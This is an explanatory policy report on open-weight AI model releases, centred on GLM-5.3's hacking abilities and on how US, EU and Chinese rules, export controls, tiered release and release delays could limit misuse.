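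In August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned in *The Defender's Window* that an open-weight model due at the end of the month would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He did not name the model, but The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills* reports that his post linked to GLM-5.3. Brockman urged organisations to use the time before attackers caught up and gave ten steps to take. The steps start with winning management's support and include checking every code change with AI, and a large organisation would struggle to complete them in two weeks.

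After GLM-5.3's release, Anthropic criticised the model for lacking "meaningful safeguards", as Fasano and colleagues put it. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with Z.AI, but Epoch AI's later success against Firefox supports their view that the model would help attackers.

Z.AI presented the release as help for defenders who had no access to restricted models, writing that "an open world cannot have only open attack surfaces." It offered to audit selected open-source projects and give their maintainers access for defensive work.

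The newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasted Z.AI's temporary restrictions with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, and suggested that the alarm might be greater than the threat justified. It cited Kimi K3's weak result in the joint British and American test, but that result turned out to be a poor guide to GLM-5.3.

### American policy

In 2023 President Biden ordered a study of models whose weights are widely available. The telecommunications agency NTIA published the resulting report in July 2024, with separate sections on CBRN weapons and hacking. NTIA found possible dangers in both areas but too little evidence of what open weights added. It recommended collecting evidence, evaluating it against agreed indicators, and acting if the risk became high enough, which could include restricting access to the weights of future models. President Trump revoked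 Biden's order in January 2025, and the government's AI Action Plan that July encouraged developers to publish open-weight models.

The US government now wants to test some AI models before release, but it exempts American open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released. In June 2026 Trump signed an order on AI security, and in August officials described the resulting framework to the leading companies. Ramkumar (2026) reports in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the framework asks developers to submit closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability for testing. Participation is voluntary, though executives considered it risky to skip the review.

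The exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds alone, since developers of open-weight models cannot fix a problem after release. It makes more sense as industrial policy, because the US government wants American alternatives to cheap Chinese models. The exemption may also have little effect while the most capable American models are closed. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that open-weight models could face review later if their abilities improve sharply.

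Other parts of the policy are unsettled. Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, notes that the White House's August list of 15 technologies critical to national security left out open-weight AI, and that the White House science office still had to produce a plan for AI.

U.S. officials have considered measures short of a ban on Chinese models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) describes procurement restrictions and security warnings, and says the Commerce Department examined putting several Chinese labs on its Entity List, which would require Americans to get a licence to use their technology. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the department had not done so by mid-October. Much of the pressure to list the labs came from accusations that they had copied American models' abilities by collecting the models'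 answers on a large scale, a practice called distillation. A ban for that reason would protect American companies' business, but foreign hackers could still download the Chinese models.

Export controls have a similar limit. A US rule of January 2025 would have controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted published ones, and the Trump administration abandoned it that May. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Rented data-centre chips are one plausible chokepoint because the largest models need them, but controlling access to these chips would be a weak barrier against the use of smaller or heavily compressed models.

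### The European exemption and its limits

The EU's AI Act exempts companies that publish a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence from some duties, such as preparing technical documentation for regulators. The exemption ends if the model poses a "systemic risk". The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks, whether or not its weights are public.

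The law presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of that total is

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

GLM-5.3 uses only about 40 billion of its parameters for each token, so it would cross the threshold after training on about 42 trillion tokens. Z.AI trained GLM-5, the first model in the series, on 28.5 trillion tokens, which works out to 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about two thirds of the threshold. Later training adds to this total, so GLM-5.3 may be above or below the threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, but a rule based on the number of operations can easily miss a model that became dangerous through specialised training.

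A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. It requires signatories to assess four risks: CBRN weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Nuclear risk falls under CBRN weapons and has no threshold of its own. The code also waives its requirements for protecting weights from theft if a more capable model is already available to download, so each stronger open-weight release makes more models eligible for the waiver.

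The Commission gained powers to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can fine a developer or restrict a model's sale in Europe, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

### China's unsettled position

China's decisions on release matter most, because its companies publish the strongest open-weight models. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for openness and sharing in AI, which some observers took as a commitment to open weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi went on to mention the need to keep AI secure and controllable. Chinese regulations on generative AI likewise give equal weight to development and security. Webster concludes that the government wants both and has not decided how to balance them.

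That month officials also discussed restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) lists Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI among the companies at the talks. *China Could Restrict Global Access to Alibaba and ByteDance AI Models* (2026) reports that the measures could cover open and closed models, but might apply only to future ones or never take effect. Shen (2026) reported in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that analysts thought the rules might change soon. Z.AI has since published GLM-5.3 and Moonshot has published Kimi K3.1 Pro, so any limits did not stop either release.

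The talks were partly about keeping valuable technology in China, which is a different aim from preventing misuse. A ban on foreign access could still reduce misuse abroad if it stopped companies from publishing weights. A non-binding national framework from September 2025 does address misuse, listing knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons among the dangers and warning that criminals can exploit open-source models.

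### Testing the proposals

Proposals for the next strong model range from letting developers publish it to withholding it altogether. None can remove the copies of GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro that people have already downloaded, and the effect of each depends on what developers in other countries do.

Under tiered release, vetted defenders get a model before everyone else, or get functions that other users don't. This works as long as the weights stay private. A developer could keep its strongest model closed and publish a weaker one, or a version trained without data on hazardous biology. Attackers would still have the existing open-weight models, but they would not get the new abilities immediately. The main difficulty is deciding who qualifies. Large companies are easy to vet, but a volunteer who maintains a widely used program may have no institution to vouch for them.

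A longer delay would give defenders more time, but only until another developer publishes something as good:

effective delay = the shorter of (the developer's own delay, the time until a comparable open-weight model appears)

If Z.AI had held back GLM-5.3 for six months, until mid-February 2027, the effective delay would have been about three months, because Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November and that model appears to be at least as capable. Three months is still much better than two weeks, and it would have covered the six versions of Firefox that GLM-5.3 broke into. The benefit would have been greater if Moonshot had waited too, so a delay by one company does more good when others also wait.

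"Until defenders catch up" also needs a definition. For hacking, a developer could wait until maintainers have fixed a set share of the serious flaws its model found, although new code always brings new flaws. For biology, it could wait for reliable DNA screening, which depends on governments and may take years. A delay helps least against nuclear weapons, because the main protection is control of fissile material, which a few extra months would not change much.

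Restriction by domain would block a release only if the model exceeded a limit for a particular danger. It avoids blocking a model for a high combined score that does not show which danger is high, and it gives developers a reason to filter out hazardous biology data. It is less practical for hacking, since a limit low enough to matter might block most good programming models. Weights that are already public also weaken any such limit, because another developer with enough computing power could retrain a public base model, as Z.AI did to make GLM-5.3, even if nobody published a stronger one.

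Governments would also have to agree on how to test models. They could share biology and hacking tests fairly easily, but a serious test of a model's nuclear weapons knowledge might contain secrets that the United States and China would not show each other.

Supporters of openness want no new restrictions. In July, Nvidia, Palantir, Meta and other companies sent American policymakers a letter warning against "premature restrictions", which they said would weaken competition and push users towards Chinese models (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models*). Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run open-weight models. The column *When guardrails go wrong* argues that openness makes the technology safer by exposing it to scrutiny, and accuses the makers of closed models of lobbying against their competitors. Lawfare cites an Axios source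 who said that every three to five months, leading labs or their allies ask the administration to ban open-weight models.

Their case is good for a model with low marginal risk, but much weaker for one that would be the first to give novices real help with a virus. The existence of weaker models can't justify releasing such a model, and neither can a rival's plan to publish something similar later, since the rival may change its mind.

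The argument about foreign competition is stronger. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 one day after the US government restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. The timing doesn't show that one caused the other, but American rules did not slow the Chinese release. A US ban on publishing weights would apply to American developers such as Reflection AI but not to Z.AI, Moonshot or France's Mistral.

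Countries could start with outside testing before any irreversible release, which is a smaller step than a common ban and has a precedent in Kimi K3. Withholding a model after a bad result would be a harder test of cooperation, and no government has yet said publicly what result should lead to that decision.
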